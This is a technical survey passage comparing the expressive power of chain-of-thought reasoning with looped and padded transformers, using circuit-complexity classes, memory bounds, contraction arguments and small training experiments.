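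Since T steps can simulate T gates, any problem that needs more than a linear number of steps also needs more than a linear number of gates. Proving that a problem needs that many steps would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit theory too. Until November 2026, nobody had proved such a gate bound for a problem of this kind. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI's paper on ω contains the first one, which is that checking whether n items are all different takes at least about n times a power of log n gates. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof and added a checked translation to ordinary circuits.

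This doesn't give a matching bound for CoT, because one step can compute something that takes many gates. For example, an attention layer compares each item with all the earlier ones at once, so a transformer could find a duplicate without writing any steps.

### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

CoT provably extends what a transformer with a fixed number of bits per value can compute. Such a transformer can't compute parity for inputs of every length in a single pass, but it can with a linear number of written steps. For log-precision models, the advantage of CoT in tracking five objects and in Feng and colleagues' two mathematics tasks depends on the conjecture that TC^0 is smaller than NC^1. If the two classes were equal, some fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width could track the five objects without CoT.

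Whether TC^0 equals NC^1 still appears to be open in early December 2026. OpenAI's new circuit bound is far too weak to settle the question, since separating the two classes requires a problem in NC^1 that no polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuit can solve. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, but that result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and doesn't separate any of the Boolean classes used here. Fortnow lists a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, which doesn't separate TC^0 from NC^1 either.

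*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. None of the CoT results above rely on the hypothesis, but its disproof is a reason for caution about popular conjectures.

### What the theorems imply for a model of fixed size

These classes describe what happens as n grows without limit. If TC^0 is smaller than NC^1, every fixed-depth transformer fails to track five objects at some length. The theorem doesn't give that length, and it could be very large. Merging a million moves in pairs takes 20 rounds. If each round used two layers, a 40-layer model would have enough depth for a million moves in a single pass. So when a large model fails on a hundred moves, training is a more likely reason than the TC^0 limit, as in Tang and Lu's parity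 test.

A transformer could run out of layers much sooner on problems without a known shortcut. The obvious way to evaluate a circuit with 1,000 levels takes 1,000 rounds, and most theorists doubt that any parallel method can always do it in a few dozen rounds.

Results about short CoTs can mislead in the same way. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is ten, so ten written steps count as logarithmic. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten steps allow about 10^47 different CoTs. A circuit that checks them all has polynomial size in theory but is far too large to build. Ten tokens may therefore help a real model a great deal, even though a logarithmic number of steps adds no computational power asymptotically.

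The positive results also have practical limits. A CoT of n² steps for a 1,000-token prompt is a million tokens long, and larger polynomials soon become impractical. The theorems also require the right answer on every input, so a model that is right 99% of the time doesn't contradict a theorem that rules out a perfect one. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their simulations show what a transformer can express, not what it can learn.

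## Loops and written steps compared at equal numbers of steps

Like a written step, a loop returns its results to the first layer of the block, so it can also let a transformer compute things that a single pass cannot. With equal numbers of steps, loops can do at least as much as written steps if the computation is deterministic. How much more they can do depends on several assumptions, and the theorems showing an advantage for loops don't count the computation each loop requires.

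### Reproducing written steps inside the loop

Saunshi and colleagues proved that m loops can reproduce m steps of CoT. Their looped model has a few more layers per block than the model it imitates. It also needs m blank positions after the n input tokens, one for each token that the other model would have written. Loop t has four stages:

1. The original layers run at every position.
2. A feed-forward network finds the highest-scoring token at each position and turns it back into an embedding.
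3. Attention moves each embedding one place to the right.
4. The model keeps the new values from position n + t onwards and restores the old ones before it.

Position n + t now has the right token, and no later loop changes it. Later loops still overwrite the values at positions further to the right.

In the cup example with five swaps, the first blank position holds the embedding of BAC after one loop, and the second holds the embedding of BCA after two. The CoT is stored as embeddings instead of text, and anyone with access to the hidden vectors could translate them back into text. But this is only one possible setting of the weights, and a trained loop may store its results in a quite different form.

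The simulation needs little extra width. Each hidden vector has to store its own position, the position to read from and a loop counter in binary. For 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 steps, this adds 33 numbers to each vector. The network that finds the highest-scoring token is much larger, because it compares every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion hidden units, although a smaller design may exist.

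Looping also takes more arithmetic than CoT with a cache. Each loop recomputes all 2,000 positions to add one useful token. If one update means running the block once at one position, 1,000 loops make two million updates, while CoT makes about 2,000. The proof also assumes that the CoT model always writes its highest-scoring token.

### Problems that need only a logarithmic number of loops

The simulation doesn't show that loops are ever better than written steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found problems where they are, if TC^0 is smaller than NC^1. They proved that about log n loops are enough to recognise any regular language and to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, so this result covers tracking five objects.

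CoT needs more than a logarithmic number of steps to recognize the hardest regular languages or solve the path problem, because with only logarithmically many steps it stays within TC^0. Extra width can't replace the loops either, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

An earlier construction for regular languages needed different weights for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's uses the same weights for every length. To send information to the right place, each position must divide small whole numbers and find the remainder, which they show seven layers can do. Each loop must also erase its intermediate results, because a transformer layer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it.

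An ordinary transformer can contain the same computation with its loops unrolled, so the theorem also gives input sizes that a fixed number of layers can handle:

| Layers | Length of string | Nodes in graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

By these figures, four more layers are enough to handle a string twice as long, and two more are enough for a graph twice as large. Some setting of the weights can handle inputs of these sizes, and a better construction might handle larger ones.

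### Loops match circuit depth exactly

Xu and Sato extended the comparison to any power of log n, proving that a looped transformer with about (log n)^k loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, and that Coconut can do the same with as many continuous thoughts. Both results allow the width to grow polynomially with n and give each number about log n bits. With a fixed number of bits, the class is AC^k instead, which is TC^k without majority gates.

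To run a circuit, the looped model stores the value of every gate in one hidden vector. First, attention copies all the inputs to each position. In every loop, the feed-forward network recomputes all the gates from the stored values and completes one more level of the circuit. Flags mark which values are ready. Coconut uses the same feed-forward network and passes the whole vector as its next continuous thought.

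Conversely, a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate one run of a fixed block, so a stack of (log n)^k such circuits can simulate the whole loop. The stack's total depth is on the order of (log n)^k.

CoT with (log n)^k steps can't get beyond TC^(k−1). The proof groups the steps into (log n)^(k−1) blocks of log₂ n steps each, and applies the enumeration argument for logarithmic CoT to each block. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of texts a block could contain is

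V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V)

This is a polynomial in n because V is fixed, so a circuit can include a separate part for every possible text. Each part checks all the steps of its text at once. For each step, it simulates one forward pass on everything before that step and compares the result with the proposed token. Because the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, exactly one text passes every check, and a layer of OR gates copies that text to the output.

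The circuit can therefore simulate a block in some constant depth D, however many steps the block contains. The blocks must run in order because each one needs the text of the earlier ones. The total depth is D · (log n)^(k−1) and the number of gates stays polynomial, so the computation is in TC^(k−1). With n = 1,024 and k = 2, for example, the circuit simulates 100 written steps as ten consecutive blocks, each of depth D.

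The same trick fails for loops because a hidden state with polynomially many bits has exponentially many possible values, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to try. CoT's cache also holds many bits, but the text determines all of them, so the circuit only has to try the possible texts.

*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives a more general version of this contrast. With polynomial width, T loops can compute whatever polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth about T can. Li and colleagues proved that T written steps correspond to a circuit with about T gates, each of which may compute any function in TC^0. More loops add depth to the circuit, while more written steps add gates. The two methods are equally powerful when the number of loops and the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, because either method can then compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can.

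### Ten loops against 1,023 written steps

Suppose a problem has 1,024 inputs that must be combined in pairs, then the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one is left. This tree has ten levels and 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 merges. A looped model can do all the merges in one level at once, so it can finish in ten loops. Chain of thought that writes down one merge per step takes 1,023 steps.

A very small network is enough when the merges compose moves of five objects. Saunshi and colleagues construct one with a single layer and two attention heads. For 1,024 moves, it has a width of 54 and 14,442 hidden units in its feed-forward network. In the first loop, each of the last 512 positions fetches two neighbouring moves and composes them. In the second loop, the last 256 positions do the same with those results, and after ten loops the last position has the answer.

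CoT can also do several merges in one written step. If a forward pass has enough layers for five rounds of merging, one step can combine 32 inputs. The model then needs 32 steps for the groups and one to combine their results, or 33 in all. A looped model with the same layers needs two loops, so its advantage falls from a factor of 100 to about 16.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems of this kind. The table gives accuracy in percent:

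| Loops or written steps | Composing 64 permutations | Paths in a graph | Arithmetic expressions | Edit distance between strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
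| 64 steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The permutation results fit the theory closely. Merging 64 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model went from chance accuracy (0.8%, or one in 120 orders) at four loops to perfect accuracy at six. CoT succeeded with 32 steps only when trained with a method that gradually removes written steps. When the researchers instead kept an evenly spaced selection of steps, CoT needed all 64.

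Loops compare less well on edit distance, where 64 written steps beat eight loops. However, on the last two tasks the looped models apparently worked on problems of size 32, while the CoT models worked on problems of size 16.

### What the comparison assumes

Xu and Sato's result for (log n)^k steps allows a different model for each input length and lets the width grow polynomially with that length. In practice, the same model, with a fixed width, handles inputs of different lengths. The construction also copies the whole circuit to every position. For the tree of 1,024 inputs, each position would redo all 1,023 merges in each of the ten loops, more than ten million merges in total. Xu and Sato chose this construction to keep the argument simple, and they note that spreading the work over positions can reduce the width.

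Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) avoid both assumptions in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by adding blank positions (padding) instead of width. They prove that a transformer with one fixed set of weights, polynomial padding and about (log n)^k loops can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC^k.

Without loops, transformers with padding can solve exactly the problems in TC^0. For example, to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, the model can assign one blank position to each choice of three numbers, fetch them with attention and check all the sums at once. Merrill and Sabharwal show that every problem in TC^0 reduces to logical formulas over a fixed number of such choices, and that each level of the formula takes one layer. This method can require many positions, about a billion for three choices among 1,024 inputs.

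The proof of the looped result uses the problem of evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)^k. This problem is complete for TC^k, meaning that a program with very little memory can translate any other problem in the class into it. A padded model that can solve the path problem in log n loops can also carry out such translations, and it then evaluates the circuit level by level.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that letting the weights change with the input length doesn't raise this limit, as long as a program with little memory can generate them. With a fixed number of bits, the limit for looped, padded models drops to AC^k.

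Padding doesn't raise the upper limit on what short CoT can compute, because a single pass over polynomially many positions is still in TC^0 and the grouping argument still applies. Concluding from this limit that loops are strictly more powerful at (log n)^k steps requires assuming that TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k. If TC^0 and TC^1 turned out to be equal, log n loops and log n written steps would solve the same problems in Xu and Sato's setting.

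### Equal arithmetic and equal time

When both methods use the same amount of arithmetic, the result for the tree can reverse. Suppose the loop and the written steps use the same block, which can do one round of merging each time it runs. Ten loops over 1,024 positions take 10,240 position updates. CoT reads the prompt once and then processes one new position per step, for a total of 2,046 updates. With that many updates, the looped model can complete only about two loops, which merge the inputs into groups of four.

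Most of the loop's updates are unnecessary. The first pass has 512 merges to do and the last has one, yet each pass recomputes all 1,024 positions. A loop that updated only the positions with a merge to do would make 1,023 updates in total, and would use less arithmetic than CoT as well as fewer steps.

Xu and Sato justify counting a loop as one written step on the grounds that the two take similar time to run on hardware that a written step leaves partly idle. For the tree, CoT would be faster only if a loop took more than about 100 times as long as a written step, which seems unlikely on a machine with one user and a short prompt. But when a provider serves many users at once, their requests use the idle hardware. If running time then grows in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, the ten loops take five times as long as the CoT.

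When each of 1,000 results depends on the one before and no shortcut exists, loops have no advantage over written steps. They still need about 1,000 repetitions, and standard looping recomputes every position each time.

### Counting by random sampling

So far the CoT model has always written its highest-scoring token. Language models usually sample tokens at random, and Xu and Sato use this randomness to prove a result in favour of CoT for approximate counting.

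The formula "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃" is true for five of the eight ways to set its variables. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 settings, too many to check one by one. For formulas of this type, an OR of several ANDs, random sampling gives a good estimate of the number of settings that make the formula true in polynomial time. No known deterministic method matches it.

A randomised approximation scheme estimates a count to within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Xu and Sato assume that some self-reducible counting problem has such a scheme but no deterministic equivalent. A problem is self-reducible if fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

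CoT can carry out the scheme, because earlier work showed that a model that samples its tokens can simulate any randomised Turing machine. A looped model or Coconut may sample its output tokens, but its hidden computation between those tokens is deterministic, so an ordinary polynomial-time program could simulate it. If that computation could approximate the count, the program would be the deterministic scheme that the assumption rules out.

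The result extends to sampling solutions uniformly at random. Three of the formula's five solutions have x₁ = 1, so a model that writes out solutions one variable at a time should start with x₁ = 1 three-fifths of the time. Each next-token probability is a ratio of two solution counts, so a model that gets all of them nearly right has in effect solved the counting problem. When Xu and Sato trained models to sample graph colourings, the CoT model's samples were closer to uniform, while the looped model favoured a smaller set of colourings.

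The proof separates random from deterministic computation, rather than tokens from hidden states. CoT that always picks the highest-scoring token is also deterministic, so it has no advantage here. The formal version of the proof explicitly requires the hidden computation to be deterministic, which excludes Huginn because its loop starts from random noise. A program that draws all its random numbers at the start is as powerful as one that draws them as it runs, if it has room to store them. A loop with a random start could therefore run the same sampling method, given enough width or padding.

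A trained loop might not keep that randomness. If the loop is a contraction, it reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, so the noise can't affect the answer. Huginn nearly always settles, but this doesn't prove that every starting state leads to the same result. Adding fresh noise in each loop would be a more reliable source of randomness. A fair experiment would compare a looped model with this added noise to CoT, and each of them to its deterministic version.

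The assumption behind the counting result is also open to doubt. Many complexity theorists expect that randomness adds no essential power to polynomial-time computation. If this holds in its strong form, which covers yes-or-no questions where borderline cases don't matter, every randomised approximation scheme has a deterministic equivalent. A program could test whether the count is clearly above some threshold, then try other thresholds until it had approximated the count. Xu and Sato's separation would then disappear, though sampling might still be simpler and faster.

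Xu and Sato also use different assumptions in their two comparisons. They allow loops a different model for each input length when the problem is a yes-or-no decision, but require one set of weights for all lengths when the problem is counting. If the weights could also vary with length for counting, they could store a string of random bits that works for every input of a given length at a given accuracy. Leonard Adleman's 1978 argument shows that such strings exist for randomised decision problems, and it carries over to approximate counting. A deterministic loop with such a string built in could run the sampling method.

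### Moving written steps into the loop

A model can also loop several times for each token it writes. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a transformer that runs r loops per token and simulates a Turing machine. The number of weights and their precision depend on the Turing machine but not on the input length or on r.

The construction stores the machine's memory in queues, which are lists that the model reads at the front and extends at the back. Suppose there is one queue of length seven, so each step reads the symbol added six steps earlier. With three loops per token, forward pass 3 carries out steps 9, 10 and 11 (counting passes and steps from zero). It reads the symbols added in steps 3, 4 and 5, during pass 1.

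Each loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier positions. The first loop of pass 3 needs the first symbol of pass 1, the second loop needs the second and the third needs the third, so each loop can read the symbol it needs. This works because the queue length, six, is a multiple of the number of loops, three. Zhou and Lu choose queue lengths that are multiples of r for any number of loops r. The written text shows the machine only at steps 6, 9, 12 and so on.

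The figures below are for a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of memory, and they ignore constant factors. The whole number k is fixed in advance. A larger k means more queues and attention heads but fewer steps.

| Resource | One loop per token | r loops per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | t · s^(1/k) | t · s^(1/k) / r |
| Positions that attention can read | s | s / r |
| Loops run one after another | t · s^(1/k) | t · s^(1/k) |
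| Total cached state | s | s |

The model writes fewer tokens but does just as much serial work, whereas the loop on the tree saves sequential steps. The length of a CoT therefore doesn't necessarily show how much serial computation a model did.

The theorem requires r to be at most about s^(1/k), which is about 100 for 10,000 memory cells and k = 2. The number of tokens therefore never falls below roughly t, or one for each step of the original machine. The extra loops replace the additional tokens needed to simulate the machine with queues, but the theorem doesn't show that they can also replace the tokens for the machine's own steps.

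The written tokens are also codes for machine states, not sentences in which a model explains its reasoning. Zhou and Lu assume that the input is already in the cache in the right arrangement, and they don't count the computation needed to put it there. They did no experiments. They suggest that training could be difficult because predicting the next token would check only every r-th state. Looping also doesn't reduce the memory the computation needs. The cache covers fewer positions but stores a separate entry for each loop, so its total size stays proportional to s.

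## What a loop can compute when its memory is fixed or its state converges

The theorems on circuit depth let a loop's memory grow with the size of the problem, through extra width or blank positions, and they don't require its state to converge. A loop can probably do less than those theorems suggest, however long it runs, if its memory is small and fixed or if it pulls every starting state towards a single fixed point.

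### A fixed state must eventually repeat

Suppose the prompt stays the same, the loop uses no randomness and its state takes up S bits. The state has at most 2^S possible values, so it must repeat one within 2^S loops. Because each state determines the next, the loop then cycles through the same states, and further loops produce no new ones.

For a state of three bits, the limit is eight loops before the state must repeat. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, so its limit is about 10^19,728 loops, far more than any computer will run. In practice, the size of the state matters more than the repetition, because every intermediate result the loop carries forward has to fit in those bits.

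CoT adds memory with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier text unless old tokens drop out of a limited context window. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds only log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, so one vector has the raw capacity of about 3,900 tokens.

### Why a vector holds less than its raw capacity

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, placed a vector in front of a text and trained the vector until the model reproduced the text almost perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book and up to 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied about 4,500 to 4,900 bits that the model could not have predicted without it, or roughly 7% of the 65,536 bits used to store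 it.

Much of the remaining capacity is probably unusable because small differences between two vectors often don't change the network's output. Training affects how much information the network can extract from a vector. Pythia-1.4B extracted about 800 bits from one vector and Llama-3.2-1B about 2,100, even though their vectors are the same length.

A loop also has to write its state, which is harder because it has only a few passes, whereas Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for every text. They note that trained encoders rarely fit more than about ten tokens into a vector when compressing text without loss. But none of these models had been trained to read such vectors, so a looped model might do better.

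The figure of 17 bits per token is also an overestimate. The longest book passages carried only about three bits per token, because the model could predict most of the text. A vector may therefore still hold more information than a thousand tokens of ordinary prose, if a loop can learn to use its full capacity.

Storing a separate cache for each loop doesn't multiply the useful memory either. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that Huginn's cached entries barely change between late loops. Storing the differences between loops at two bits gave an error 346 times smaller than storing the entries themselves at two bits. In Ouro, whose state keeps changing, the error was only ten times smaller.

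### Three kinds of memory

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) compares reasoning methods by the memory they can change and carry from one step to the next. This memory excludes the weights, the prompt and any scratch work within a step.

| Method | What it carries forward | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop | s vectors, called slots, that read the prompt but never write to it | s · d · p |
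| Sequence-state loop | One vector at each of n positions, including blank ones | n · d · p |
| CoT | ℓ written tokens from a vocabulary of V | ℓ · log₂ V |

Here d is the width and p is the number of bits per number. With d = 4,096 and p = 16, a single slot holds 65,536 bits, and a sequence-state loop over 1,000 positions holds about 65 million bits. A CoT of 10,000 tokens holds about 166,000 bits.

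Zhang's main theorem is that an ordinary computer can simulate T steps of a compressed loop with working memory on the order of

s · d · p + log n + log T

The simulator stores the slots and computes everything else from the prompt as needed. To compute attention for one slot, it reads the prompt three times. It finds the highest score on the first pass, sums the exponentials of the scores on the second, and sums the weighted values on the third, without ever storing the individual scores. After applying the feed-forward network, it saves the slot's new value and reuses the scratch space for the next slot. It keeps a second copy of all the slots because each update can also read the other slots' old values. Running a million loops adds only a 20-bit counter.

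Suppose a loop's s · d · p is at most some power of log n. If such a loop could evaluate any given circuit, then every problem in P could be solved with memory at most some power of log n, because circuit evaluation is complete for P. Most theorists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. CoT of polynomial length can evaluate any given circuit, so if they are right, it solves problems that no such loop can, even one that runs for more than polynomially many steps.

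This limit does not apply to sequence-state loops, because their memory grows with the number of positions. Saunshi and colleagues' simulation of CoT implies that they can solve every problem in P if given enough blank positions.

Memory and running time can partly replace each other. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to decide whether a path links two nodes with only about (log n)² bits, by trying each node as a midpoint and checking the two halves one after the other in the same memory. For 128 nodes this can take up to 7 × 10^16 checks. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer needs only seven loops for the same graph size, but it uses more memory. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looped Transformers* that the construction adds n³ blank positions to the n² that describe the graph, which comes to more than two million for 128 nodes. They suggest experiments that vary the number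 of loops and blank positions separately, to find out which a trained model benefits from.

### Testing the number of slots

Zhang also trained small models to follow several chains of pointers at once. Each of 16 cells points to a cell, and the model must give the cell reached after four hops from each of k different starting cells. An answer counts as correct only if all k endpoints are right. Every model ran 16 loops, and the figures are percent accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

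| Chains | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Sequence-state loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 54 | 100 |

The compressed loop almost always failed when it had fewer slots than chains, but having enough slots didn't guarantee success. With eight slots it failed on eight chains, and with 16 slots its result on eight chains ranged from 11% to 99% across training runs.

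The theorem's memory limit doesn't explain why models with too few slots failed. Eight positions among 16 cells take 32 bits, and one slot has 64 numbers, so a single slot could hold all eight endpoints many times over. The models apparently learned to use each slot as a register for one chain. Zhang acknowledges that the number of slots isn't a literal limit on bits here. The experiment also kept the number of loops fixed, so it didn't test whether extra loops could make up for missing slots, and it included no CoT model.

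A second experiment tested recall of key-value pairs in a different architecture, a gated linear-attention model that compresses the text it has read into a state of fixed size. The median state dimension needed for 90% accuracy was 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs. This supports the general link between memory and workload, but the model had no loops over depth.

### A contracting loop forgets where it started

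Convergence also limits memory. If each loop halves the distance between any two states, it erases about one bit of the difference between them in each number. With 16-bit numbers, almost nothing of the starting state remains after 16 loops. If each loop instead multiplies the distance by 0.9, this takes about 105 loops. To keep a result longer, the loop must recompute it from the prompt.

Huginn seems to do something like this. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that a concept Huginn computes by its second or third loop stays readable through all 16 loops studied, but that the re-injected prompt, not the recurrent state, sustains it. In Ouro, a concept disappears at the boundary between loops, and the next loop derives it again.

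### From contraction to a limit on computation

Contraction also limits how many loops can affect the answer. The limit below is an inference from Banach's theorem and Xu and Sato's result, not a published theorem. Suppose that for inputs of size n:

1. every loop shrinks the distance between any two states to at most c times what it was, where c is below 1 and doesn't depend on n;
2. the starting state is at most n^a away from the fixed point;
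3. all states within n^(−b) of the fixed point give the same answer.

The distance n^(−b) is the readout margin. After T loops the remaining distance is at most c^T · n^a, so the answer is final once this falls to n^(−b), which happens when

T ≥ (a + b) · ln n / ln(1/c)

Since a, b and c are constants, the number of loops that matter grows only as log n. The table uses a = b = 1.

| Input size | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
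|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 loops | 132 loops | 1,380 loops |
| 1,048,576 | 40 loops | 264 loops | 2,759 loops |

The answer won't change even if the loop keeps running for n² steps. With the polynomial width and log n bits per number that Xu and Sato assume, a loop that meets the three conditions can therefore solve only problems in TC^1. If TC^1 is smaller than P, such a loop can't evaluate circuits of every depth, but CoT and loops that don't contract can.

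This still leaves a great deal. TC^1 contains the path problem, tracking five objects and parsing context-free languages. Nor can the limit be lowered in general. Take a loop that evaluates a circuit with log₂ n levels, one level at a time, and let the distance between two states be (1/2)^k, where k is the lowest level at which their gate values differ. Each loop makes the states agree on at least one more level, so it at least halves the distance. The output depends on level log₂ n, so it is final once the distance is below 1/n. This loop meets all three conditions, and the same reasoning covers any fixed multiple of log₂ n levels. (Banach's theorem holds for distances of this kind as well as for norms.)

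A related theorem supports the idea that contracting processes aren't very serial. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent processes that may receive new input at every step. If small errors shrink at a steady rate in the long run, a parallel computer can find all T states in time at most on the order of (log T)². Their method guesses every state at once and then repeatedly corrects the whole sequence. When errors grow instead, the corrections can converge too slowly to be useful.

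### When the contraction factor approaches 1

The first condition requires the same c for every input size. If L is 1 − 1/log n, the number of loops that can matter rises to about (log n)², which allows everything in TC^2. If L is 1 − 1/n, it rises to about n log n. If 1 − L may shrink as fast as 1/n^k for any fixed k, the bound permits polynomially many loops, and the limit from convergence disappears.

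L can also depend on the particular input. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, give a loop that finds 1/x without ever dividing:

y ← y − η(xy − 1)

For x between 0 and 1 and a step size η below 1, each loop multiplies the error by 1 − ηx. With η = 0.5 and a starting value of zero, getting within 1% of the answer takes 7 loops for x = 1, 90 for x = 0.1 and 919 for x = 0.01. The loop contracts for every x in this range, but no single contraction factor c below 1 holds for the whole range.

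A theorem shows that loops of this kind, with a simple update and a contraction factor that varies with the input, can reach any function whose slope is bounded near each input, even if no single bound holds for all inputs. The theorem covers functions of a fixed number of real variables and doesn't measure the computation inside one loop, so it doesn't conflict with the TC^1 limit.

### When the norm hides the work

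The running-sum loop contracts with L = 0.5 in a suitable norm, yet it needs n loops. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the loop's starting distance is exponential in n, which violates the second condition. Each sum has twice the weight of the next in that norm, so if the last sum has weight 1, the first has weight 2^(n−1).

For 20 bits, the starting distance can be as large as 2^19, and the final sum must be within one half of the correct value. Banach's bound guarantees the answer after 21 loops, although the loop needs only 20. So a small contraction factor implies a limit only when combined with the starting distance and the readout margin, both measured in the same norm.

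### Rounding

Real hardware rounds the state on every loop. If rounding moves the state by at most δ each time, the state ends up within δ/(1 − L) of the exact fixed point and may then keep jumping between neighbouring values. The answer still settles if the readout margin is larger than δ/(1 − L). With a margin of 1/1,024 and L = 0.9, the rounding error per loop has to stay below about 0.0001. About log n bits per number are enough to keep the rounding error small enough as the margin shrinks, so the argument still holds at the precision that Xu and Sato assume.

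The formula δ/(1 − L) covers the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction. Measurements on Huginn suggest that the errors add up to less than this. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* reports that rounding Huginn's cached entries typically produced a combined error only 14% larger than independent errors would have.

### Local contraction and several attractors

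Many loops contract only near a fixed point. Banach's bound then applies only once the state enters that region, so it doesn't limit how long the state takes to get there. A loop could run any polynomial-time algorithm and then stay at the answer, which would be a fixed point, so convergence alone doesn't keep a loop within TC^1. That limit requires contraction from the start, at a rate that doesn't get worse as problems grow.

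A loop with several attractors can do a long computation to reach the right one. Loops without input injection must reach different attractors for different prompts, because the prompt affects only their starting state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that for almost all weights, such a loop has only finitely many fixed points if its states are bounded. If it contracted everywhere, it would have just one fixed point and would settle on the same answer for every prompt. A loop without injection can therefore be useful after convergence only if it does not contract everywhere.

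Input injection removes this problem because the fixed point can move with the prompt. But when injection in Zela and colleagues' Sudoku solver was strong enough to force a single fixed point, the solver no longer reached the solution. With an input weight of 0.1, the loop didn't converge, and at the trained weight it reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. The model may need the slower, less uniform dynamics to search.

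### Which models the limits could apply to

The memory limit applies to models that compress their working state into a few slots or a fixed summary. It doesn't apply to Coconut, which adds a vector to its cache with every continuous thought. Standard looped language models also have a vector at every position, but a causal mask prevents each position from storing anything that depends on later tokens. If the question comes at the end of the prompt, only the last few vectors, and any blank positions after them, can hold results that depend on the question. Xu and Sato's looped model avoids this restriction because all its positions can attend to one another.

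Huginn is the best candidate for the convergence limit among the language models tested so far. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured what one loop does to a small disturbance in five model configurations, and only Huginn shrank it, to 0.892 of its size. At that rate, a disturbance halves about every six loops, and about 2.6% remains after 32. If every pair of states shrank at least this fast, the example with n = 1,024 would be final after 122 loops. But 0.892 was measured on particular states and is not a bound on all of them, and nobody has measured how it changes as problems get larger.

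Huginn's answers seem to settle well before its state does. Halving its number of loops raised the loss by only 0.0018, although a disturbance to the state would still be about 16% of its original size at that point. The same researchers trained another model with a fixed eight loops, and its state changed by 26% of its size in the first loop and by 41% in the last. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect that model's computation to be finished by the last loop.

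Training can push other models towards contraction. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the spectral radius at randomly chosen loops. The penalty makes the model a more plausible candidate but doesn't establish the first condition, since even the running-sum loop has a spectral radius of zero.

Even solvers designed to converge may not contract at every step. *Reasoning on the Simplex* ran Movahedi and colleagues' FPRM for 8,000 steps and tested its final states. On 75% of 128 puzzles, one loop still enlarged a small error in some direction. The researchers treat this as a diagnostic, not as proof that the states are unstable, but it does mean those loops don't contract in the ordinary norm.

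For most current language models, the number of loops is a tighter limit than either memory or convergence. A model that always runs four or 32 loops has a fixed depth, which keeps it within TC^0 between tokens whether or not its state converges. The TC^1 limit would matter for a model that could run more loops on larger problems, but it would apply only to the computation between one token and the next. If the model carries results forward in its CoT, it can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens.

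## What training can find within these limits

A proof that loops can simulate written steps shows only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent has to reach those weights through many small changes, each of which must lower the error on the training examples. If all nearby weights perform about equally badly, the gradient gives almost no direction, even when perfect weights exist elsewhere.

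### Why hidden steps are harder to learn

Suppose the right answer is the parity of four particular bits among 100, and a model has to learn which four. Finding three of them predicts the answer no better than finding none, because the fourth bit flips the answer half the time. If the training text also gives the parity of each pair, the model can learn one pair at a time and then learn to combine them.

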